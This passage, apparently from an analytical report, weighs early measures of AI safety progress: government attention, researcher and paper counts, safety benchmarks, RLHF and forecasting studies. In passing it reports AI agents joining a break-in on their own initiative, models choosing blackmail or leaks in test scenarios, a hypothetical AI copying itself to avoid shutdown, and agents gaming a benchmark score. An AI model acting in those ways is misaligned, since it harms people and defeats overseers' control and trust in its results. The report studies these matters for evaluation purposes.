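The date also seems to matter. Once a government is racing, a warning can't do much to start the race. If the same campaign made the race only 1 point more likely, it would lower the risk by 0.14 points. So someone could reasonably think it was a mistake to alert governments in 2016 and still favour alerting them now. The drawback of waiting is that a government already committed to winning may be harder to persuade.

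### Washington and Beijing

In late September 2026, with the US and Chinese governments both paying close attention to AI, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open an emergency channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks that the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November. The channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

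The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Trump had just told the summit that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

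The rivalry continued that week. On 15 November the State Department announced that ten governments, including the United States, had agreed to protect AI supply chains. China's foreign ministry responded by objecting to closed groups. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted American chips through data centres in other countries. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the agreement on military AI would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

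Someone who fears a race can point to the chip controls, but the talks are decent evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, in which two alarmed governments can't cooperate at all. They are much weaker evidence that binding limits will follow. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident that America is ahead. If he is right, a warning that China is catching up could make cooperation harder, even if it drew more attention to AI.

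### What surveys can test

The surveys don't test either argument directly, but they give some evidence on how the public reacts to the risks of AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and found that those who saw AI as a high risk, and those who knew more about it, were more likely to want regulation. Support for regulation was highest in China, the UK and the US, so the public in the two main rival countries, China and the US, is not asking for an unregulated race.

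*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses survey data from the United States, also finds that people who see more risk are more likely to want to slow AI down or ban some kinds of it. In the American data, people who trust companies to develop AI safely are less supportive of regulation, but the seven-country survey found no significant link between support for regulation and trust in technology firms.

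Both studies weakly support the argument that attention leads to rules. They show correlations, and a person who already dislikes technology companies may both see more risk and want more regulation. Both also surveyed citizens, who, unlike governments, don't have to worry about falling behind a foreign military.

Researchers could better test part of the argument by briefing a random selection of state legislators on AI risk and comparing their bills with those sponsored by other legislators. That could show whether warnings lead to rules, but not whether they lead to a national race, because states don't run foreign policy.

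### Who drew the attention?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 18 that year to 131 in 2023. Stanford HAI considers the rise consistent with the arrival of generative AI. But the Future of Life Institute also published its open letter in 2023, and companies lobbied heavily that year. These causes probably strengthened each other, since legislators who have just used a chatbot are more likely to listen to a campaigner's warning. The 113 extra witnesses therefore can't be correctly divided among the causes.

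Dates can help show whether an incident prompted a bill. Two days before the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced on 23 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the bill looks like a response to it. The FRONTIER Act was introduced on the same day, but its sponsors had published a draft of an earlier version in June, so the break-in can't have been its origin.

Even the Kill Switch Act probably owes more to earlier work than its date suggests. Few legislators could write such a detailed bill in two days, and Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, had co-chaired the previous Congress's AI task force. The bill is also a poor match for the break-in, which began in a test of an unreleased model. It covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that companies offer to others. This suggests that the sponsors already had much of the bill ready and that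 the break-in determined when they introduced it. If so, advocates who helped develop the ideas deserve some credit for the bill, but not for the attention it received.

Some of the attention has nothing to do with catastrophe. Many people object to data centres because of noise and pollution, and the exit poll asked about AI and data centres together. A spying scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia strengthened the push for bills restricting chip sales to China. A safety funder who took credit for the growth in attention during 2026 would also be taking credit for the effects of the scandal and the objections to data centres.

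### The four tests

Government attention is easy to count, but the things that matter are harder to measure. An alternative is to ask whether any authority could lawfully stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Two people who read the same laws should usually agree on the answer. In the EU, the answer has been yes since August 2026, at least for the EU market. In the United States, the Kill Switch Act would create this power at the federal level, but Congress has not passed it.

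*Attribution* is poor for government attention in general but better for particular provisions of a law. Lawyers can compare a statute with earlier drafts and reports to see which ideas survived, as with SB 53 and the experts' report. They still have to judge whether someone else would have proposed the same ideas.

The total amount of government attention fails the test of *direction*, because an order to dismantle safety rules adds to it as much as an order to write them. Binding limits on frontier developers do better on this test, since most people who worry about catastrophe want some. But even binding limits could make things worse if one country's rules slow down its careful companies and leave a careless foreign rival alone. Chip controls restrain Chinese developers but also give China a reason to race.

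*Coverage* is incomplete because the most harmful government response may be the least visible. The counts will tend to include the rules that advocates wanted, which are on the public record, and miss the race that their critics fear, which may involve secret military programmes. Public records also can't show whether officials would use their powers in time. Someone could score a campaign as a success because it produced a law that lets officials shut down models, and learn only in an emergency that no official was willing to do so.

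## Does the growth of alignment research show progress?

Alignment research is supposed to show developers how to build a safe model, which a law that lets officials stop a dangerous one doesn't do. Several of the decisions that people want to score, including training grants and the work on RLHF, aimed to produce more of this research. The field has grown, but it is harder to say how far the growth has lowered the risk of catastrophe, and some of the research has also helped companies sell AI.

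### Counting people

Stephen McAleese lists organisations that work on AI safety and estimates how many full-time workers each has. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he estimated a total of about 400 people, with 300 in technical research and the rest in areas such as governance. In 2025 he estimated about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other areas.

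He finds the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimates staff numbers from their websites. People who work at the organisations have told him that some counts are too low and others too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical safety staff at about 18, while the 2025 list has 10. Someone at LCFI, the Cambridge centre that rated companies' policies, guessed that only a quarter of the 25 people listed there work on governing transformative AI. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 workers in one entry and 40 in the other.

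The biggest omission is probably people who work on safety at places that don't call themselves safety organisations, such as university departments and Chinese institutes. The company figures are also small, with 40 technical safety workers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These entries may be among the least reliable, because McAleese had to work from public web pages.

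Some of the growth may come from better searching. The 2025 list has 294 non-technical workers at organisations founded by 2022, nearly three times the 100 counted for the whole non-technical field in 2022. Those organisations may have hired many people since then, but the 2022 count probably missed some too. In 2022 a reader said that CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, had well under ten researchers focused on safety. The 2025 list gives it 20.

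### Counting papers

AI safety papers are easier to find than AI safety researchers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 as AI safety papers. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, though the 2026 data cover only two of the three conferences.

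*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a similar method on ten conferences, including the same three, and found that 2,182 of 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 were about safety, or 3.1 percent. The three-conference count gives 3.2 percent for the same years. The two results are close even though the teams defined safety papers separately, but both teams used language models to read abstracts, so the results may share some errors.

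ETO, a Georgetown project that tracks new technology, uses a broader definition that tries to include everything commonly linked to AI safety and security. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. Safety research grew by 312 percent over that period but still made up only about 2 percent of AI research, because the rest was growing too. The three conferences, by comparison, accepted only 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023.

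ETO's *AI safety* gives a sense of how broad this is. Its top ten companies for 2019–2024 include the German engineering company Bosch but not OpenAI or Anthropic. In the conference count, 74 safety papers have an OpenAI author and 51 have an Anthropic author.

ETO's figures also change between editions. American organisations accounted for 30 percent of the safety articles in the 2018–2023 data and 21 percent in the 2019–2024 data. Moving the period by one year can hardly explain such a drop. A likelier cause is the more accurate data on authors' affiliations that ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions.

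Conference counts leave out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much safety research appears, and no count of publications includes the research that companies don't publish.

### Is safety catching up?

The number of people working on AI safety grew 2.75-fold between 2022 and 2025, but the rest of AI also grew quickly. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* gives the number of authors at NeurIPS, one of the three conferences, for the same years.

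| What is counted | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI safety workers | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |
| Technical AI safety workers | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Authors at NeurIPS | 9,617 | 25,677 | 39% |
| All papers at the three conferences | 4,998 | 12,249 | 35% |
| Safety papers at the three conferences | 48 | 744 | 149% |

The number of people working in AI safety kept pace with AI research, but the number in technical safety fell behind. The number of safety papers grew about four times as fast as the conferences did. These results are hard to reconcile if the same people are behind both. There was one conference safety paper for every six technical safety workers in 2022 and five for every four in 2025, and researchers can't have become nearly eight times as productive in three years.

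Most of the extra papers seem to come from people outside the head count. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder that specialises in safety. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text was available had such a link. The search misses some links, but it would have to miss a great many to change this conclusion.

Some of these outsiders have probably become worried about advanced AI, while others may be doing much the same work as before and calling it safety because the word has become fashionable. A classifier that reads only abstracts would have trouble telling the two groups apart.

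The resources behind AI models have grown much faster than either count. Stanford HAI estimates that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or about 36-fold over three years. The gap in funding is also large. At Coefficient Giving, Bergal's team, which funds training and other ways of bringing people into the field, gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Anthropic's $65 billion funding round was about 400 times as large.

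Alignment research needs to keep up with computing power if every new generation of models fails in new ways. In that case, a field that doubles while computing power grows 36-fold is in serious trouble. But if solutions found on today's models also work on larger ones, the field could fall further behind every year and still solve the problem in time. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so comparing the two growth rates can't show whether alignment research is making enough progress.

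### What the papers are about

A total also doesn't show what people are studying. Of the safety papers at the three conferences, 657 (more than a quarter) are about interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model. Another 457 are about alignment training, which includes RLHF. Only 34 are about scheming and deception, and 9 are about control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is working against its developers.

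Conferences may underrepresent these small areas because people who work on them often publish elsewhere. Even so, a total of 2,328 would do little to reassure someone who thinks deliberate deception by AI systems is the main danger.

Weighting each paper by its relevance to catastrophe would help, but *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* doesn't do this because language models judged relevance poorly and human judgments sometimes conflicted. It instead uses a seven-point scale to score how central safety is to each paper, and concludes that funders should now care more about the quality of research than the number of papers.

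### Do safety scores improve because of safety research?

Instead of counting papers, one could check whether AI models are improving on safety benchmarks, standard tests of qualities such as honesty and fairness. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether these benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability.

They started with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, including school mathematics and medical questions. They used the weighted combination of these scores that varied most between models as each model's capability score. This combination captured about 71 percent of the variation. They then ranked the models on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated how closely each ranking matched the ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical.

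| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding bias in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
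| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

The ordinary benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.68 on average, so the first four safety benchmarks look like additional capability tests. A company could raise its scores on them by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress on safety.

Greater capability can raise a model's safety score whether or not anyone does safety research. A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful. The Brier score, which is often used to measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, correlates with accuracy at 0.96 across chat models, but it can still show whether a technique improves a particular model. Crediting safety research with a better score requires comparing the same model with and without the technique.

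A high correlation can even be good, because it means that larger models will avoid misconceptions without special effort. In the last two rows, however, more capable models did worse.

### What later studies found

The models in the 2024 study are now old, but later work has mostly added to the doubts. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They found that safety benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. A funder could therefore see progress or decline on the same quality depending on which benchmark it chose.

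The BBQ benchmark is meant to measure social bias. Ren and colleagues found that scores on its unambiguous questions correlate with capability, and criticised developers for using them as a safety measure. Desai and colleagues later found that BBQ's accuracy score correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Companies often report no other bias score when they release a model, so Ren and colleagues' criticism seems to have had little effect.

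Testing AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, is no easier. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four agent-safety benchmarks. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of past agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

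F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

π is 0.527 in R-Judge, so this program scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

The benchmarks also ranked the models' safety differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked safest of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge it recognised only 4 percent of the safe records as safe, the lowest figure of the 18. The two benchmarks test different behaviour, so both results can be right. AgentHarm's score also doesn't distinguish refusing a harmful task from trying and failing, so a weak model can look safe.

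Wang and colleagues' results show that small samples can mislead. With seven models, they saw a clear trade-off between the two benchmarks (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models it disappeared (+0.02).

Some of the results are encouraging. AgentHarm scores correlated fairly well (0.72, after adjusting for general knowledge) with scores on a separate test of whether models resist being tricked into giving harmful answers. So a benchmark can measure something real if its users describe it narrowly, as resistance to harmful requests rather than safety in general.

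The last two rows of the 2024 table show the most worrying pattern. In fictional scenarios that gave models a chance to blackmail someone or leak secrets, Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge tended to behave worse (−0.44). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) surveys 40 benchmarks and notes that several of their developers report something similar, with more capable models misbehaving more or proving easier to attack, but it does not verify those reports. If the pattern holds, some of the growth in safety research is going into problems that get worse as models improve, and those problems could keep getting worse even if the field doubled its output.

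### RLHF, research with two uses

Preference benchmarks such as MT-Bench measure something close to what RLHF trains for, since RLHF rewards answers that people prefer. Scores on them are also closely correlated with capability. In his 2023 defence of RLHF, a year before the safetywashing study, Christiano rejected any vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment.

He still thought his early work on it was worthwhile. In his view, the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is for people to judge its actions and train it towards the ones they approve of. He expected this to run into trouble because people can't reliably judge actions whose consequences they don't understand, and a system might behave well only until it could do serious damage.

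Researchers needed a basic version that worked before they could work on these deeper problems. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong once it worked. RLHF removed that obstacle and supplied parts for more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge.

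Critics also worry that RLHF hides problems and creates a false sense of security by making models look well behaved. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF to see what it hides. He thought that without RLHF, developers would have used cruder fixes and learned less.

His critic in the comments had a different complaint, which was that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models. GPT-3 had been available for more than two years without causing a sensation, and in the critic's view RLHF was approximately the only difference between it and ChatGPT. He added that he had made this argument before ChatGPT came out, and that people in the field had answered that RLHF couldn't matter much commercially, or companies would already be working on it. (He allowed that he might be misremembering the details.)

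Christiano disagreed, and thought ChatGPT became popular because OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation and made it easy to try, at a time when the public was underestimating language models. In his view, training it on examples of good dialogue, without RLHF, would have worked about as well. In principle, a company could test this by giving users two versions of the same model, one trained each way, and seeing which they kept using. The test would not show whether the version without RLHF would have gone viral in 2022, but it would be better evidence than either man had.

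This kind of research isn't good just because somebody else would have done it soon, though people often defend it that way. If Christiano's team brought RLHF forward by a year, the world got both its benefits for alignment and its commercial effects a year early. If the team brought it forward by only a month, both effects are smaller. The sooner others would have done the work, the less the decision to do it mattered, but this doesn't change whether the decision was good or bad.

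Replaceability can turn a net harm into a net benefit, or the reverse, only if one effect is more replaceable than the other. Christiano thought that RLHF would matter more to companies over time, and that they would be increasingly certain to develop it anyway. If so, his team's early work added little to commercial development but gave alignment researchers a real head start. The critic replied that defenders of RLHF had also told him that nobody else was likely to do the work.

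Christiano judges later work by whether it addresses an important way that alignment could fail. He wanted researchers to train models to answer correctly when people can't easily check, to build small laboratory examples of the failures they fear, and to fix cases where a model apparently knows something and doesn't tell its users. A paper that only makes a chatbot more pleasant fails this test, even though a classifier might label it as alignment training.

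### The funder's surveys

If counting research is unreliable, a funder can still ask whether its grants brought researchers into the field. Bergal's team ran career surveys in 2020 and 2023 to evaluate its grants and support what she calls the multiplier argument. According to this argument, someone who persuades one equally talented friend to join the field for life adds almost as much as they would by working in it themselves. The argument fails if careers are too hard to influence, so the surveys are important to it.

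In 2023 respondents named their main influences without being given options. University groups came first, with 25 percent of respondents naming one, followed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours with 20 percent and effective altruism conferences with 12 percent. Eleven percent named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing about AI risk. The open question was a good choice, because people would have been more likely to pick the funder's own grantees from a list.

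MATS had only 2 percent, or six people, in the survey. It ranks first in the conference count, which credits each paper to the organisation that led the work, with 48 papers. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the programme was still young in 2023. But a funder who ranked its grants by the survey would have put MATS well below many organisations that it later outranked in the conference count.

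The surveys leave out people who took part in a programme and then did something else, as well as people whom the programmes put off. If 82 respondents name a university group, the groups may have persuaded 82 of the 200 people they reached or 82 of 20,000. Bergal acknowledges that this kind of work can do harm by misrepresenting ideas, alienating possible allies or giving influence to people who make the field worse. A survey of those who stayed will miss most of that harm.

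The influences people name also aren't always ones they needed to enter the field. Ryan Kidd, who now helps to lead MATS, told Bergal about online writing he read at school, a university group he helped to run, an introductory course, the pilot of MATS and a workshop in Berkeley. Any of their funders could claim him as a success. He might have entered the field if any one of the five had been missing, but perhaps not if they all had been.

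The surveys are weakest on whether the careers did any good. One person Bergal interviewed, Gabe, went through a student group at Harvard, a training camp and an internship at Redwood Research, and then joined OpenAI. This would count as a success if safety-minded staff make OpenAI more careful, but it might be a loss if such staff sped up AI, as Greenblatt thinks, and the survey would record the same answer either way.

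### Research by AI systems

Bostrom expects AI systems to help with safety work, and the more of it they do, the less head counts will show about the field's total effort. If each of 600 technical researchers supervised AI agents that did the work of three more people, the field's effort would equal that of 2,400 researchers, but the head count would still be 600.

A paper count would include the extra work, but also any worthless papers the agents produced. People would have to check the results, and alignment research is not well prepared for this. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study that looked for five signs of careful practice in alignment papers. None of the sampled papers had independent verification, although most were open about their limitations.

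Agents can work quickly when they have a score to improve, but they may raise it in ways that defeat its purpose. On R-Judge, for example, an agent told to raise a model's F1 score could get 0.69 by making the model answer "unsafe" to everything. A human researcher would notice the problem, and an automated one might too, but somebody has to check that it did. That checking is much harder to automate safely than running experiments.

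### Scoring a decision by the research it produced

There are good measurements of the share of conference papers that mention AI safety as their subject, but poor ones of the number of people doing the research and the value of their findings.

Research is easier to attribute to a funder than government attention is, because researchers name their funders. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the 2,328 conference papers, and the next most frequent philanthropic funder appears in only 10. The count of 120 is a rough upper limit on the papers Open Philanthropy paid for directly, though the search misses some acknowledgements. It leaves out papers by people who entered the field because of Open Philanthropy's grants and later had other funding, and it includes papers that would have been written without those grants.

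It is not obvious whether more alignment research makes AI safer, and RLHF is the clearest example. One way to reduce the risk of counting harmful research as progress is to ask whether a developer that cared only about profit would have paid for it anyway. If so, the funder has probably added little, and what it did add may have sped up AI development. For example, research on whether a model is hiding its intentions is more likely to improve safety than research on making its answers more agreeable, at least until customers start to demand models that don't hide their intentions.

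Some critics reject the direction in which the field is growing. Silva found that safety papers overtook AI ethics papers between 2020 and 2025, and that only 11 percent of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none makes it central. Silva argues that a field that leaves out the harms Black people already suffer hasn't made AI safe by growing. This objection is mostly about which outcomes people should care about, so it bears less on a score for human extinction risk. But anyone who uses the field's growth to measure how much good it has done should answer it.

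*Coverage* is the hardest test for this measure because research lowers the risk only if developers use it. The number of papers, the number of researchers and benchmark scores can all rise while the companies building the most capable models don't use the results. The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 370 in 2024 to 999 in 2026. Over the same period, Anthropic's grade for existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's index did not improve.

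## Which early events would change forecasters' estimates of the final risk?

The number of alignment papers can't show how much they lowered the risk of catastrophe. A surrogate index uses past cases to estimate how early measures relate to the final outcome, but there are no past cases of transformative AI. The nearest substitute is to ask forecasters how likely they think a catastrophe is, and how likely they would consider it if a particular early event happened.

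In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts on AI or on catastrophic risks, and three were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100, then named events that were at least 10 percent likely and would change that estimate a lot. The result is a conditional tree, in which each event splits the future into a branch where it happens and a branch where it doesn't, with a new estimate of the risk on each.

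The team turned the ideas into 75 questions with rules for settling the answers. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. They later spent about 20 minutes each on a shorter list, which also included popular questions from forecasting websites for comparison. Eleven experts answered a few of the questions. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25 percent and the experts put it at 16.8 percent. Neither group represents its profession, because the researchers mostly recruited experts who were worried about AI and superforecasters who were not.

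### What an answer is worth

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 17 percent. She thinks some event has a 20 percent chance of happening, and that she would raise her estimate to 34 percent if it did. Her estimate if it doesn't happen is then already determined, because the two branches have to average out to 17 percent:

(0.17 − 0.20 × 0.34) / 0.80 = 0.1275, or 12.75 percent.

If an event would raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk, its absence must lower that estimate, if only slightly. This is easy to get wrong. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often started with inconsistent answers, rating extinction together with the event as more likely than extinction overall. The survey software asked them to revise those answers.

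The value of information measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from finding out whether the event happens. Let p be the current estimate and q the estimate after the news. The size of the update is

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The value of information is the average update over the two branches, weighted by how likely each one is. In the example D is 0.0844 if the event happens and 0.0069 if it doesn't, so the value is

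0.20 × 0.0844 + 0.80 × 0.0069 = 0.0224.

A question that revealed for certain whether extinction will happen would have the maximum value, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0.456 when the probability of extinction, p, is 17 percent. The study reports each question's value as a percentage of this maximum, so this question scores 0.0224/0.456, or 4.9 percent.

Watching for an event that would double the forecaster's estimate therefore removes, on average, only about a twentieth of her uncertainty. If the same event had a 1 percent chance of happening, it would score about 0.2 percent, because she would expect to learn little from watching for it. A low score can mean that an event would barely change her estimate or that it is unlikely to happen.

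### How the four early measures score

Several of the questions come close to the early measures of AI safety.

| Event | Early measure it resembles | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Timeline | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| A machine beats graduate students in a broad exam before 2040 | Timeline | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| An AI arms race by 2030 with no clear leader | Number of developers | 0.26% | 0.37% |
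| Any legal limit on computing power in the US before 2050 | Government attention | 0.13% | Not asked |
| AI spending is huge, alignment looks hard and Congress pays little attention | Government attention and alignment research | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | Alignment research | 0.28% | Not asked |
| No AI that is both very capable and aligned exists by 2070 | Alignment research | 0.37% | 14.71% |
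| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the world responds poorly | None | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of bank accounts, elections or travel by 2030 | None | 3.55% | 1.26% |

Events in which AI does serious harm would change the superforecasters' estimates most, while the experts' estimates would depend more on whether anyone had solved alignment. None of the 23 questions the superforecasters scored is about how seriously companies take safety. The original 75 included one about developers ignoring warnings of catastrophe, but it was left out of the shorter list.

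The questions also match the measures only loosely. The question on computing power would count a limit set by a single American city, but not a law that let officials stop the release of a dangerous model. Its score of 0.13 percent is therefore weak evidence about such a law.

The events that would most change forecasters' estimates are the least useful for judging a decision. A million deaths would be strong evidence about the final outcome, but a funder can't wait for that to find out whether a grant worked. A grant that prevented the deaths would be a great success, but there would be no event to observe.

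The individual scores are also unreliable. The 3.55 percent for people being shut out of accounts and elections comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who scored it at 25 percent. That person gave the event a 0.5 percent chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. The other seven scores averaged about 0.5 percent. The 6.34 percent for a million deaths also depends on one forecaster's strong opinion.

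The question about deep learning revenue scored zero with every superforecaster who rated it in the quick round, but two months later it ranked second among the questions to be settled by 2030. For that set of questions, the correlation between the quick scores and the slower ones was 0.03, so one round hardly predicted the other. Scores for questions to be settled after 2030 were much more stable. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions' average scores, and they caution against putting much weight on the ratings. They had better evidence that questions from their interviews were more informative than popular ones from forecasting websites. For events up to 2030, the interview questions scored about nine times as high.

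So I wouldn't use these numbers to rank the four early measures. But they are evidence that no single measure is informative enough to change every sensible person's mind.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute had already looked for such an event in April and May 2023, by bringing together people who disagreed about AI risk. It calls the project an adversarial collaboration and published it as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven participants were experts who were worried about AI and had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy or others in the effective altruism community. The other eleven were sceptics, made up of nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and on video calls, and searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on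 the project and the median worried participant 31.

| Median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between them.

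Learning the answer to one of the best questions in the study would be expected to close about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of sceptical and worried forecasters, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. Another strong question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, and the worried group would be reassured if years went by without one. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities did little to separate the groups, although people usually watch these to judge how close transformative AI is.

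The two groups agreed about much of the future. Both thought there was about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking, but they disagreed about what would happen once it did. The median worried participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the world, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. An early measure can do little to settle a disagreement about what happens after the period it covers.

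One highly informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about the risk. Such changes are reasonable to learn from but a poor basis for a score, because if forecasters follow each other, a decision that persuades a few respected people could change the average forecast without changing the risk.

### A warning can move the estimate either way

The experts in the conditional trees study thought extinction would be 1.9 times as likely if AI systems shut large numbers of people out of their accounts, elections or other parts of ordinary life. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum summary of the study, was surprised by this. He accepted that such an event would be a sign of a more dangerous world, but he thought it might also frighten companies and governments into taking the risk seriously. He didn't think it was obvious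 which effect was larger.

The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that this kind of event might not provoke a useful reaction. It also said the adversarial collaboration had asked about a different kind of warning, a series of events in which AI kills many people or does great damage. In that study, the worried group said its estimate of the risk would *fall*, mostly for the reason Aldred gave. Many of the same people took part in both studies.

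An invented example shows how both answers can make sense. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard to control or easier to control, and the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent in the hard case and 4 percent in the easier one. A warning event happens in 30 percent of the hard cases and 10 percent of the easier ones. If nobody reacts to it, the risk is 23.5 percent when the event happens and 15.4 percent when it doesn't, because the event is more common in hard cases.

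Now suppose people do react, and their precautions cut the risk by a tenth, to 21.2 percent. The event made the world safer by prompting those precautions, but forecasters who saw it would still be right to raise their estimate from 15.4 percent. They would have reason to lower their estimate only if the precautions cut the risk by more than about 35 percent.

A conditional forecast can therefore mislead about a warning, just as it can about a pause. If a funder paid for tests that revealed a dangerous ability, and companies took more care as a result, forecasters would still raise their estimates of the risk and the funder would get a negative score. McCaslin and colleagues didn't ask participants to separate events that cause risk from events that only reveal it, because a conditional tree is only meant to predict.

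Some events would move the two groups' estimates in opposite directions. If there is still no highly capable aligned AI by 2070, the experts would multiply their risk estimate by 1.5 on average, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. The researchers think the superforecasters may have taken this to mean that nobody had built any AI that capable.

The break-ins of 2026 offer a chance to check some of these answers early. In one of the 75 events, an AI system costing more than $5 million seeks power and its developers try to disable or destroy it in response. Hacking on its own initiative counts as seeking power, but somebody would have to decide whether OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack qualifies. The superforecasters said such an event would multiply their estimates by 2.4 on average, and the experts said 1.4. The institute could ask the same people for their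 estimates now and see whether they have changed by similar amounts. This would test whether people can predict how they will react to news, but not whether their reaction is right.

### Asking which goals are good

Another approach is to ask informed people which developments they would like to see, without asking for probabilities. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities, a think tank, sent a survey to 229 people it believed knew about longtermist AI governance, which is policy work on AI motivated by its effects on the far future. Of these, 107 replied. Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey because the field lacked a clear strategy.

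The survey was about intermediate goals, which are more specific than "reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe" but less specific than a particular project. Rethink Priorities gave an example from global health, developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. Most early measures of AI safety count progress towards an intermediate goal, so a survey like this is directly relevant to the test of direction.

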